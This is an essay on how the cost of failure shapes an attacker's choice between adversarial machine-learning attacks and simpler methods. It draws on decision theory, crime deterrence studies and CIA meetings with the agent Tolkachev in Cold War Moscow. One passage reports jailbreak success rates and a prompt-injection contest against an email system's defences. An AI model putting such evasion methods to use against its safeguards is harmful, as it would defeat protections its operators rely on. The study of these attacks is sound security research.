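# How the cost of a failed attack shapes an adversary's choice of methods

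## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Machine-learning systems sort email, match faces against passport photographs and pick out vehicles in aerial images. People can sometimes get past such a system by altering its input, such as by misspelling a word in a message, wearing a shirt with a printed pattern or changing a photograph too slightly for a human to see. Researchers described attacks of this kind on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups worked out how to compute such changes for neural networks, and a very large literature followed. Much less of it is about who would use these attacks, or whether a person with a lot to lose would trust one.

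The argument is that attackers who lose more when they fail should prefer reliable methods, even ones that succeed slightly less often on average. A spammer loses nothing when a filter blocks a message, and can change a few words and send it again. A spy caught at a border may lose liberty or life, the people who helped, and the disguise itself, since the guards now know to look for it. Suppose one disguise works 80 percent of the time on average but might work only 30 percent of the time against the cameras at this border, and the spy cannot find out beforehand. Another works 75 percent of the time against any camera. According to the argument, someone in the spammer's position would choose the first disguise, but the spy would choose the second. Attacks on machine-learning systems tend to resemble the first disguise and older tricks the second, so attackers with a lot to lose should mostly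 avoid machine-learning attacks.

### The basic terms

An evasion attack changes the input to a machine-learning system already in use so that the system gives the wrong answer. A common example is a spam message with a misspelt product name. Tampering with the data a model learns from is a separate kind of attack, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls poisoning. The altered input in an evasion attack is called an adversarial example. Some researchers use that term only for tiny changes to an image, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applies it to any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. The broader definition fits real attacks better, because real attackers seldom care how small the change is.

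Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. According to NIST, researchers study this case to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet. In a black-box attack, the attacker at most sees the model's answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A black-box attacker can send many slightly different inputs and watch the replies, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 of them. That is a small number for a researcher with an account on a commercial service, but a traveller in front of a border camera may get only one attempt.

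A transfer attack can work without any replies from the target model. The attacker trains a stand-in model, called the surrogate, builds an adversarial example against it, and hopes that the example also fools the target. This suits an attacker for whom failure would have serious consequences, because all the early failures happen in private. However, the attacker can only guess how likely the example is to work on the target.

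The average success rate is the share of test attempts that succeed. If a lock pick opens 70 of the 100 locks in a shop, its average success rate is 70 percent.

### An average over a test set and the odds of one attempt

Papers on evasion attacks nearly always report an average of this kind. Gilmer and colleagues write the usual measure, which the field calls adversarial robustness, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p(x,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(f(x+\delta)\neq y\right)\right]$$

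Here *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is its correct label, *δ* is the attacker's change and *f* is the model. The bracket equals 1 when the model gets the altered photograph wrong and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over photographs drawn at random from the data. As they point out, the measure is therefore an expectation over a data distribution and not a worst-case guarantee, because the photographs are drawn at random even though *δ* may be the most damaging change the attacker could find for each one.

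Researchers have decent reasons for measuring attacks by their average success rate. They need to compare defences, and for that they need a number that another laboratory can compute on the same data. Gilmer and colleagues grant that fixed, quantifiable rules made follow-up work easier, though they complain about what the rules leave out. *Ares* (2022), a framework that stages attack and defence as a war game, keeps the count of successfully attacked samples as one of its two default measures and notes that most earlier work did the same. It also lets the user penalise the attacker for being detected, which an average success rate does not account for.

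The average success rate gives the odds of a single attempt only if that attempt is a random draw from the same pool as the test. This is close enough to true for a spammer who sends a million messages, and the average largely determines the spammer's income. The spy makes one attempt, at one camera on one evening. Suppose a disguise works in every daylight photograph in a test set and in none of the photographs from dusk, and 70 percent of the set is daylight. The paper reports a success rate of 70 percent, but the spy is certain to get through at noon and certain to fail at dusk, so the odds are not 70 percent at any hour. A spy who doesn't know the hour could still use 70 percent as a best guess, but it would be a guess about whether the attempt will fall in daylight or at dusk, and more tests on the same photographs would not improve it.

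Recent work on language models shows that a reported success rate can be much higher than the chance that a single attempt works. The attack in this work is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce an answer its developer wanted it to refuse. A common success rate, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), counts a goal as achieved if any one of *K* attempts works. When each attempt has the same independent chance *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so an attack that works 1 percent of the time succeeds about 60 percent of the time over 90 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the same calculation for 392 tries and gets 98 percent. The chance per attempt is still 1 percent, and that is the relevant figure for an attacker who would be jailed after a first failure.

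A single success can also be due to luck. *The Great Pretender* (2026) raises the number of evaluations per verdict from one to ten and finds that the success rate can drop sharply, because some prompts had passed the single evaluation by chance.

At least one developer now publishes a figure for each kind of attacker. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the share of individual attempts that drew a harmful response and the share of scenarios in which any attempt did. In cyber attacks, influence operations and some other areas, individual attempts rarely succeeded, yet a persistent automated search could still find a working path in most scenarios. The per-scenario figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep retrying, and the per-attempt figure to one who cannot, though the per-attempt figure comes from a search that deliberately explores many unproductive paths.

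*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in sneaking instructions past the defences of an email system. Teams that eventually succeeded had made, on average, 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, so a team could not have confidently predicted its own total. Even far more efficient attacks usually fail a few times before they succeed. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a well-defended classifier of handwritten digits by drawing a line at random across the image, and needed a median of six queries to find an error. Five failures before a success would not matter to a spammer, but each would mean arrest for a spy.

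### The stop sign and the single chance

The argument has two sources in machine learning research. Gilmer and colleagues criticised a large body of papers on defending image classifiers from small changes to images, many of which gave security as their motive. For each scenario in those papers, they asked whether an attacker would prefer an adversarial example to a method that doesn't involve machine learning. The most popular scenario was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Making a subtle alteration takes effort and expertise, and the result may not work on the car's model. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and "would be 100% successful".

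The same reasoning applies to licence plates. A plate designed to make a traffic camera misread it achieves little if a person then looks at the photograph, so a driver would do better with a spray meant to make the plate unreadable in the photograph to both people and machines.

The stop sign example shows why an attacker might choose a simpler method, but it is a rather poor example of caution because nobody in it goes to prison. The vandal pushes the sign over because that is easy and it works, and would do so even if failure had no consequences. A fallen sign is also obvious to everyone who passes, and designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that an attack that is harder to notice may last longer before anyone detects it and may be easier to deny. Those are large advantages for a spy. A cautious attacker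 might prefer the subtle method, provided it works, precisely because failure has serious consequences.

Security planners were already ranking threats by how easy they are to carry out. In *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, Jackson and Frelinger (2009) proposed that planners faced with an endless supply of imagined terrorist plots should worry most about the easiest ones. A decade earlier, Schneier (1999) had also considered the attacker's character in *Attack Trees*. An attack tree is a diagram of every route to a goal, such as opening a safe, with a cost or a chance of success on each branch. Which branches matter depends on the attacker's traits, and Schneier includes risk aversion among these, along with skill, access and money. Organised criminals may be willing to go to jail and terrorists to die, so the threat of punishment will not deter every attacker as much as it deters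 the spy.

The argument's other source is *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which makes the consequences of failure part of the problem. The attacker has to use a transfer attack, cannot query the target, and does not know its training data or the exact set of categories it recognises. The attack is worth launching only above some minimum success rate. Richards et al. also assume that a failed attack alerts the defender, so the attacker gets only one chance. A "safe" decision therefore has to start from the lower tail of possible results. The experiments vary how much the surrogate and the target have in common, which provides evidence about how low that tail reaches.

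Two features of this set-up limit what it can support. First, Richards and colleagues openly assume that the attacker dislikes uncertainty, but they do not test this. Second, the attacker's single chance is a whole campaign, a batch of altered inputs whose success they measure by how far the target's accuracy falls over test data. That fits a malware author who releases a thousand files on one day. It fits a spy with only one face to disguise less well, because a campaign's average result can be dependable even when some individual attempts fail.

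Raff, Benaroch and Farris combine the two ideas in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025). (Raff also worked on the 2021 study, so this is more a restatement than an independent confirmation.) They advise most companies against paying for hardened models, arguing that attackers usually have easier routes and that attacks succeed far less often without full knowledge of the target. For example, someone who wants to falsify a diagnosis would find it easier to alter the medical record than to doctor the scan undetected. They acknowledge that the near-zero probabilities they give to some attacks rest partly on their own judgement. They make an exception for governments, whose adversaries have the resources to pursue many routes at once. They also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, the machine-learning attack will eventually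 be the easiest one left.

### Arithmetic, psychology and machine learning

The argument combines claims of quite different kinds, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The arithmetic is the firmest part of the argument. The worse the consequences of failure, the higher the chance of success an attacker needs before attacking is better than staying at home, and a little algebra gives the break-even point without any assumption about temperament. But the argument needs more than this. In the example of the two disguises, if the spy accepts 80 percent as the first disguise's odds of getting through, and capture would be equally bad in either disguise, then the first is the better choice for the spy, as it is for the spammer, however terrible the prison. The prospect of prison may persuade the spy to stay at home, but it does not on its own make the 75 percent disguise preferable.

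Deriving that preference requires a further claim about the attacker's mind, usually that the attacker is ambiguity averse. Ambiguity aversion means preferring known odds to unknown odds even when the best guess of the unknown odds is better. Risk aversion is a separate trait, a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble with the same average payoff, and it matters when the prizes differ. In the model of *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem* (2021), a risk-seeking attacker chooses ransomware, while a risk-averse one facing the same odds chooses a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing. The model assumes these attitudes, so its result isn't evidence about which attitude real attackers have.

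Writers on security sometimes confuse an attacker's attitude to risk with how much it would lose by failing. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) describes an evasive attacker that holds back because detection would bring comparatively large losses, and classifies it as risk-averse. But a risk-neutral attacker would also hold back if it had enough to lose from detection.

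Evidence about temperament has to come from what people do, and it is hard to interpret. Terrorist groups, for whom failure can be fatal, typically favour reliable and inexpensive methods, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks over the past decade. This fits the argument, but one would also expect it of groups short of money and engineers, as CSIS describes many of them. These groups also adopt new technology once others have proved it. In 2023, for example, the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab.

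Experiments can settle the machine-learning claims, at least for a given generation of models. They can measure how often an attack works on a model the attacker has never had access to, how much that rate varies with the lighting or the training data, and whether the attacker can establish a lower bound on the chance of success in advance. Ian Goodfellow added a separate view to the paper he wrote with Gilmer and colleagues, in which he says that security depends partly on whether a model's errors are easy to find, common to many models and highly repeatable. If attacks became repeatable in that sense, the cautious attacker's main objection to them would disappear, even if nobody's psychology changed. Experiments on a model cannot establish that a simpler and more dependable method exists for the job. One plainly exists at a road junction, but for a border crossing, or an aircraft parked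 in view of a satellite, someone has to find out what methods people have used.

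## When certainty is worth more than a better average

Whether an attack is worth attempting depends on the chance of success, the gain from success and the cost of failure. Call these *p*, *G* and *L*, and count staying at home as zero. The attack brings *G* with probability *p* and costs *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so its average payoff is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. That payoff is zero at the break-even success rate:

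$$p^{*}=\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If an attacker would lose as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding, they must succeed half the time to break even. If the loss is nine times the gain, the break-even rate is 90 percent, and if it is 99 times the gain, the rate is 99 percent. A spammer loses almost nothing when an email fails, so almost any success rate is enough until the email provider starts closing accounts.

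Even an attacker who is indifferent to risk needs at least a 99 percent chance of success when the loss from failure (*L*) is 99 times the gain from success (*G*). An attack that works 95 percent of the time gains half of *G* on average when *L* is 9*G*, but loses four times *G* on average when *L* is 99*G*.

An attacker will also find it hard to check whether a method meets a high break-even rate. If the method never fails in private tests, five successes are enough for 95 percent confidence that it works more than half the time. The same confidence that it works more than 90 percent of the time takes 29 successes, and for 99 percent it takes 299, all under the conditions of the real attempt. A spy service may have a long record of border crossings on forged papers, but it is unlikely to have 299 trials of a new disguise against a camera it has never had access to.

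Risk aversion raises the break-even success rate further. Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function, which converts payoffs into satisfaction and flattens as payoffs rise, so losing a unit reduces satisfaction more than gaining one increases it. With *u*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*x*) and *G* and *L* both equal to 1, success is worth about 0.63 and failure about −1.72, so the break-even rate rises from 50 percent to about 73 percent. A risk-neutral attacker would need the same rate if the loss were 2.7 times the gain.

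### One attempt with two possible outcomes

The spy was better off with the 80 percent disguise than with the dependable 75 percent one. For any single attempt that either succeeds or fails, the method with the higher overall chance of success is better, as long as neither the prize nor the penalty depends on the method. The attacker's expected utility is then *p* × *u*(*G*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(−*L*), which rises with *p* for anyone who would rather succeed than fail, however risk-averse they are.

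Uncertainty about the odds doesn't change this result. Suppose the first disguise has a five-in-six chance of working 90 percent of the time at this border and a one-in-six chance of working only 30 percent of the time, for an overall success rate of 80 percent. Of 600 spies in this position, about 480 would get through in the first disguise and 450 in the second, so choosing the more dependable second disguise would lead to 30 more arrests. Richards and colleagues would have an attacker start from the lower tail of possible results, but for a lone traveller the 80 percent already includes that tail.

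The 80 percent has to be the spy's own best guess for this border, not just a figure from a test set. Some of what looks like a preference for certainty may be sensible distrust of published averages.

Uncertainty can even be useful to an attacker who can resolve it before acting. Suppose the spy needs an 85 percent chance of success to break even, and neither disguise offers that when the type of camera at the border is unknown. If an accomplice can find out the type, the spy can travel in the first disguise when its chance of success is 90 percent and stay at home when it is 30 percent. Knowing the type doesn't make the dependable disguise worth using, because its chance of success never reaches 85 percent.

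### When everyone fails together

The comparison changes when many people rely on one method. Suppose an intelligence service has to send ten couriers past similar checkpoints. Method A works for all ten in 80 percent of settings and for none in the other 20 percent. Method B works for each courier 75 percent of the time, independently of the others. The service loses an average of 2 couriers with A and 2.5 with B. But the chance of losing seven or more is 20 percent with A and about 0.35 percent with B. A service that could recover from losing three people but not seven has good reason to choose B.

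This depends on the damage growing faster than the number of arrests. If every lost courier does the same damage, A is still better. The choice also depends on how many losses would be disastrous. B has an 8 percent chance of losing at least five couriers, well below A's 20 percent, but a 22 percent chance of losing at least four, slightly worse than A.

The purpose of the operation can matter more than either average. If all ten carry the same message and only one has to arrive, A fails once in five operations and B less than once in a million. If each carries one part of a machine and all ten parts are needed, A succeeds 80 percent of the time and B less than 6 percent. Similarly, a vehicle that a camera checks repeatedly may have to fool it every time.

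Ten copies of one adversarial example, shown to ten cameras that run the same model, would tend to succeed or fail together, so they resemble method A. The service can limit the danger of method A by sending one courier ahead and waiting for news. If that courier is arrested, the others stay at home, and the average loss falls from 2 couriers to 0.2. The precaution works only if the news is true, because captors who made the first courier report a safe arrival would catch the other nine as well.

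### When some failures cost less than others

So far, every method has carried the same penalty for failure. In practice, a traveller stopped in a silicone mask has more to explain than one stopped in sunglasses, who can take them off and apologise. Suppose a success gains 1. A method that succeeds 80 percent of the time but loses 5 when it fails has an average payoff of −0.2, while one that succeeds only 70 percent of the time but loses 0.5 when it fails has an average payoff of 0.55. To break even, the first method would have to succeed about 83 percent of the time, and the second only about 33 percent.

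Drug offenders seem to make choices of this kind. *Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses*, a review of 34 studies, describes some strategies for avoiding punishment and others for making it lighter. The studies covered the two types about equally, but that doesn't show that offenders use them equally often.

An attacker who reasons this way wants the method whose failure would harm them least, which is not necessarily the most reliable one. It could even be an adversarial example, if the alteration is subtle enough that the attacker could deny making it.

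### Unknown odds and sure things

Some people would still choose the 75 percent disguise for a single crossing with equal penalties. Daniel Ellsberg described the preference behind this choice in a 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Given a choice between betting on red and betting on black for the same prize, most people choose red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", again for the same prize, most choose "black or yellow". Both popular bets have known odds, but no single guess about the urn justifies choosing both, since the first makes sense only with fewer than 30 black balls and the second only with more than 30.

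A simple way to model this ambiguity aversion is to let the attacker give some weight to the worst plausible odds and the rest to the best guess. For the first disguise these are 30 percent and 80 percent. If the weight on the worst case is *w*, the disguise counts as 80 − 50*w* percent, which falls below 75 once *w* is more than a tenth. A mild dislike of unknown odds is therefore enough to reverse the choice, and an attacker who dislikes them strongly will look mainly at the lower bound on success. (Defenders who vary their checks unpredictably are counting on something similar.)

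Ambiguity aversion still leads to those 30 extra arrests in 600, and a service that taught its officers to reason about odds might try to train them out of it. Ellsberg's bets were for prizes, so they are weak evidence about people who face prison.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which they called the certainty effect. Given a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000, 80 percent of their respondents took the certain 3,000. When both chances were cut to a quarter, to 25 percent for the 3,000 and 20 percent for the 4,000, 65 percent preferred the chance of 4,000. The ratio between the chances was the same, but neither prize was certain any longer.

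The certainty effect leads adversaries to favour methods that cannot fail, such as knocking over the stop sign in Gilmer and colleagues' example. It gives them no reason to choose a disguise that works 75 percent of the time over one that works 80 percent of the time, because neither is certain and both lead to the same prize. The effect matters when the sure method brings less or takes more effort. A spy might give up a good chance at the whole file to photograph one page by a route that always works, or prepare for months to turn a 95 percent chance into a certainty.

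The preference reversed for losses. Kahneman and Tversky found that 92 percent of respondents would take an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000. A spy who already expects arrest may likewise gamble on an untested disguise.

### Keeping a method for later

Failure can also cost an attacker the method itself, and sometimes success does too, if the victim works out what happened. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled this for a state that knows of a weakness in a rival's computers and has to decide when to exploit it. They call the chance that the method will still work next year if the state uses it now its stealth, *S*. Its persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state leaves it alone. The stakes, *s*, vary from year to year, and the state uses the method only when they reach a threshold *T*. The value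 of holding the method is then

$$V=\Pr(s\ge T)\,\bigl(G(T)+wSV\bigr)+\bigl(1-\Pr(s\ge T)\bigr)\,wPV$$

where *G*(*T*) is the average stake in the years when the state uses the method, and *w* discounts next year's payoffs. Using the method now brings *s* and leaves a future worth *wSV*, while waiting leaves a future worth *wPV*. So the state should act when *s* is at least *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, which is the future value that using the method would destroy.

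Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the rule with stakes set each year by the roll of a die, a discount factor of 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. If persistence is only 0.1, the method will probably be useless next year even if it isn't used, so the best policy is to use it on any roll. At a persistence of 1, the best policy is to wait for a 4 or higher, because the method is then worth about 7.7 and using it would destroy about 3.5 of future value, more than a roll of 3 would bring. Greater stealth lowers the threshold. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

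By the same reasoning, a method with a lower average success rate can be the better choice. Suppose an organisation uses a method at every opportunity until its enemies work it out. One method succeeds 80 percent of the time but has a 50 percent chance of exposure with each use, so the organisation can expect 1.6 successes from it in total. Another succeeds 75 percent of the time but has only a 5 percent chance of exposure, so the organisation can expect 15. The difference in exposure risk matters to a service that will send other people the same way later, but not to an individual who plans to cross a border once.

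The stakes are different for ordinary criminals. Axelrod and Iliev point out that someone who sells stolen credit card details gains about the same in any year, so they should use a new method immediately and keep using it for as long as it works. Much the same is true of spammers.

Their historical cases are a mixed test of the model. They judge that China acted too early in 2010, when it halted exports of rare-earth metals after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other supplies, and China could not use the same threat again. They also discuss Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. They argue that it was used early because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws, which gave it low persistence. That is hard to reconcile with a figure they cite elsewhere,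 that only about 3 to 5 percent of certain browser flaws were independently rediscovered over three years. Even at 5 percent, the chance that four such flaws would all remain undiscovered is about 81 percent. A flaw can also be lost in other ways, such as through a routine software update, but the case shows how easily a modeller can choose a level of persistence that fits the decision.

### Whether real offenders avoid risk

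None of this shows how real attackers regard risk. The largest body of evidence on people who risk punishment concerns ordinary criminals, and economists first took it to mean that criminals enjoy risk. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats an offender as someone who compares the expected utility of a crime with that of other uses of their time. A 10 percent chance of a 1,000 dollar fine and a 20 percent chance of a 500 dollar fine both average 100 dollars, but a risk-averse offender would fear the first more and a risk-seeking offender the second. Judges had long believed that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment, and early estimates for seven felonies across the American states mostly supported them. Becker concluded that offenders must prefer risk, at least at the levels of punishment they actually faced.

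That would count heavily against the picture of the cautious attacker if it were right, but Becker assumes that offenders keep their gains even when convicted. A spy arrested at the border loses the gain too, because he never reaches the meeting on the other side. Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, worked out what follows when capture also takes away the gain. Take a crime worth 100, a fine of 100 and a 20 percent chance of capture. If capture forfeits the gain, the average payoff is 60. Raising the chance of capture by a tenth, to 22 percent, cuts the payoff to 56, while raising the fine by a tenth cuts it only to 58. Someone indifferent to risk would therefore respond more to a higher chance of capture than to a larger fine, and so would some risk-averse people.

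The break-even formula has the same structure, since a failed attack brings no gain. Sensitivity to the chance of capture therefore can't show that an attacker likes risk. Mungan and Klick add that foiled attempts have this effect only if whatever raises the chance of punishment also makes attempts fail more often. At a guarded border it usually does, because a traveller who is detected doesn't get across. Mungan and Klick concede that the existing evidence cannot distinguish their explanation from Becker's. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* offers another explanation for the same behaviour, which is that offenders care less about money they will receive later.

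Later research has mostly supported the judges. Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) reports that changes in police presence consistently affect crime, while lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect. The US National Institute of Justice, summarising another of his reviews in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), called the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

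In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the claim to the certainty of apprehension and singled out five studies of imprisonment that he found convincing. In Florida, offending barely changed at age 18, when young people start to face adult courts. In a study across the United States, young men expected a higher risk of jail once they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they behaved differently. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two strikes had arrest rates about 20 percent lower than a comparable group with one. The threat of nearly certain jail time, even a short stay, got people to pay overdue fines.

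Some of this follows from the break-even formula. Doubling the cost of failure from *G* to 2*G* raises the break-even rate from 50 to 67 percent, but doubling it from 9*G* to 18*G* raises it only from 90 to 95. Nagin also notes that people who are arrested can lose their standing with friends, family and employers before any judge passes sentence. If much of the cost of failure comes with the arrest, extra years in prison add proportionally less to it. Not all the evidence on severity agrees, though. *Crime and punishment in times of pandemics* cites newer studies, designed to separate cause from correlation, that find a significant deterrent effect from penalties.

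Experiments with offenders measure their attitudes more directly, and the results conflict. *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions* (Block and Gerety, 1995) found that prisoners were as good as other people at working out their financial interest but responded differently to certainty and severity. Mungan and Klick count this among the evidence that certainty matters more to criminals, but note that Lana Friesen criticised that work and reached the opposite conclusion in a 2012 experiment. *Prospects behind bars* (Pachur, Hanoch and Gummerum, 2010) found that prisoners were more risk-seeking than others in lotteries that involved losses. *The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared 518 offenders with 636 other adults in China and found the offenders more sensitive to reward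 and less sensitive to punishment.

The experiment closest to the break-even formula is in Khadjavi's *Deterrence Works for Criminals* (2014). In it, 90 inmates of a German women's prison and 92 female students could take up to 10 Taler, worth 20 euro cents each, from another participant. One version had no penalty. In the other, any theft carried a 50 percent chance of losing the stolen Taler and paying a fine that rose with the amount taken. Stealing 1 Taler risked a fine of 1.10, so the break-even rate was 52 percent and the theft lost slightly on average. Stealing 6 risked a fine of 3.35, which lowered the break-even rate to 36 percent and gave the highest average payoff.

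Under the threat of a fine, the inmates' average theft fell from 4.34 to 3.08 Taler, a borderline significant difference, and the students' fell from 6.53 to 3.67. Both groups took much less than the most profitable amount, 6 Taler. This may reflect caution, but some inmates may simply have disliked stealing, since the inmates as a group left more than half the money even when there was no penalty. The journal version of *Deterrence Works for Criminals* reports significantly more risk-seekers among the inmates than among the students, although about 81 percent of the inmates behaved as risk-neutral or risk-averse.

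In *Preferences predict who commits crime among young men*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2022) linked the results of preference experiments to official crime records, so that they weren't studying only people in prison. Crime rates were 8 to 10 percentage points higher among the most risk-tolerant men than among the most risk-averse. People who commit crimes seem, on average, to mind risk less than people who don't, though many of them may still be cautious.

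None of these samples matches spies well. Prison populations leave out offenders who have never been caught, who may include careful ones. An intelligence officer has also been selected and trained, and usually doesn't choose a method alone. The officer's superiors may accept or veto it, and they have to weigh the loss of a source or a diplomatic row as well as the officer's fear of arrest.

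## CIA officers meeting agents in Cold War Moscow

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar institute, gave military secrets to the CIA from 1978 until 1985. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) tells his story from the agency's classified files, and *The Billion Dollar Spy* (Hoffman, 2015) draws on declassified cables and interviews. Both rely heavily on the CIA's side of events, and Royden had spent four decades in the agency, so they are better sources on what CIA officers noticed than on what the KGB, the Soviet security service, did.

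An officer is an employee of the intelligence service, and an agent is an outsider who spies for it. They faced very different penalties if caught. On 13 June 1985 more than a dozen KGB men seized an officer who had come to meet the agent Adolf Tolkachev. They searched him, opened his package in front of a video camera and let him go in under three hours. He and his family had to leave the country the following week. Royden leaves the date of Tolkachev's arrest open, but the CIA's *Adolf Tolkachev* (2008) gives it as 9 June. On 25 September 1986 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that Tolkachev had been executed.

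The CIA lost a source whose information the US Air Force estimated had saved about 2 billion dollars in research and development. Dujmovic's (2016) review of *The Billion Dollar Spy* gives two dates for the estimate, mid-1980 and 1982. An officer deciding on the street whether to go on to a meeting or turn back was therefore risking his own posting, the agency's best source and that man's life.

### Turning back when in doubt

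Before each meeting, the officer made a surveillance detection run, a long and apparently innocent trip through the city to check whether anyone was following. The Moscow Times' *Russian and American Spies Square Off* (2013) gives the rule of thumb that an officer who saw the same thing twice, at different times and in different places, was probably being followed. One former officer's routes in Moscow could last for hours. Another told WTOP's *The Fog of Espionage, Part 2* (2019) about leaving a package for an agent abroad. He waited several weeks for a chance to make the run, then spent most of a day on it.

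Officers went ahead only once they had satisfied themselves that nobody was following. If they couldn't, they went home.

Such a strict rule makes sense because turning back gives up very little when there will be another chance. With *G* and *L* as in the break-even formula, let *q* be the chance of capture and *d* the cost of waiting for the next opportunity. Compared with a safe meeting, going ahead costs *q*(*G* + *L*) on average, and turning back costs *d*, provided the later meeting comes off safely. Going ahead is better only when

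$$q<\frac{d}{G+L}$$

If *L* is nine times *G*, an officer using the break-even formula alone would accept a 10 percent chance of capture. But if waiting loses only a tenth of *G*, the officer should turn back whenever the chance is above 1 percent.

The CIA tried to ensure that postponing a contact would do little harm. Royden explains that every plan for communicating with an agent had to include several alternative contacts, because no officer could know in advance which days would be free of surveillance. More than one officer also had to know the case, so that whoever was not being followed could make the contact.

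Hoffman counts 21 meetings with Tolkachev over six years, none of which the KGB detected. Royden's "more than 20" may leave out the first few, so his total could be a little higher. If each meeting had carried a 5 percent risk of detection, Tolkachev would have had about a 34 percent chance of getting through all 21. For a 90 percent chance, the risk would have to be about half a percent per meeting. The lack of detections doesn't prove that the risk was that low, since even with a 10 percent risk per meeting, all 21 would go undetected about one time in nine.

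### The price in missed meetings

Royden gives no total for the meetings that officers called off, but he describes two difficult periods. In May 1982 the CIA suspended contact for several months as a precaution. When it tried to resume, heavy surveillance of its officers forced them to abandon several planned meetings. According to Hoffman, five scheduled meetings had been missed by December.

Another five attempts to meet Tolkachev failed between September and November 1983. Only two failed because of the rule, when he waited at the meeting place and no officer could shake off the KGB. He missed the other three for minor reasons.

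In April, security staff at one agent's institute asked for a list of everyone with access to information about a fighter's target-recognition system. He had given that information to the CIA the month before. He drove to his country house, burned his spying equipment and threw the charred metal out of the car on the way back. For several days he put a poison pill under his tongue whenever his boss sent for him. He wrote all this down for a meeting in September, but the CIA did not read it until November. The alarm had passed by then, but if the KGB had been closing in, the delay of up to two months might have been fatal.

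As cancelled meetings add up, waiting does more harm, and a greater risk becomes worth taking. By December 1982 the CIA's usual methods had stopped working, and although it had a great deal to lose, it was desperate enough to try a device it had never used in Moscow. An officer jumped from a car just after it turned a corner, and a pop-up silhouette took his place in the front seat before the KGB's car came into view.

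The trick was less risky than it sounds. The CIA had observed the KGB's surveillance teams for years and knew that they followed from behind and rarely pulled alongside, so a flat cutout was good enough. Someone launching a transfer attack on a model they cannot query has no such record of how the target behaves. Even when the trick worked, the KGB would realise at the end of the drive that an officer was missing, and it tended to respond by flattening tyres, blocking cars and tightening surveillance for a while, so the CIA used the device sparingly.

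Officers who turn back whenever they suspect surveillance can't meet agents if they always suspect it. In the late 1980s, officers in Moscow believed they were under constant surveillance, and The Moscow Times reports that operations almost came to a halt.

### Tolkachev's own view of the risk

Tolkachev risked execution, but he was less cautious than CIA headquarters. In 1978 headquarters wanted to communicate with him through dead drops, hiding places where one side leaves a package for the other to collect, because it thought these were safest. Tolkachev objected in April 1979 that an officer had to be free of surveillance either way, so they might as well meet and get more done. The CIA came to agree with him.

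They disagreed for longer about cameras. The CIA first gave him a miniature one to use in his office, but almost all of the dozen or more rolls he shot with it were unreadable. He then got an ordinary Pentax, clamped it to the back of a chair at home, and by the end of 1979 had delivered more than 150 excellent rolls. But to use it he had to smuggle secret papers home from the institute at lunchtime. After the scare of 1983, the CIA refused to replace the Pentax he had destroyed and supplied only newer miniature cameras. Most of those pictures came out well, but in January 1985 he photographed documents about fighters for the 1990s on a cloudy day, and the film was useless.

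The Pentax was more likely to produce a readable picture, but the CIA judged that the miniature camera was less likely to get the agent killed. A general preference for reliable methods therefore could not have settled the argument over which camera to use.

Tolkachev kept asking for the Pentax anyway, and for more than the two meetings a year the CIA intended. When an officer called one of his ruses dangerous, he laughed and said that everything was dangerous. He had written in 1979 that he wanted to pass on as much as possible in the shortest time, because the end might come at any moment. If he expected to lose his access soon, it made sense to use it quickly, as it does for a state holding a method of low persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's model. He may also have cared more about damaging the Soviet state than about surviving. In either case, the threat of execution alone would not have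 made him choose the safer option.

CIA officers were more careful with one Moscow agent's life than he was. In December 1981 he offered to lend the CIA his building pass so that its technicians could copy it. His officer refused because nobody could guarantee another meeting in time to return it.

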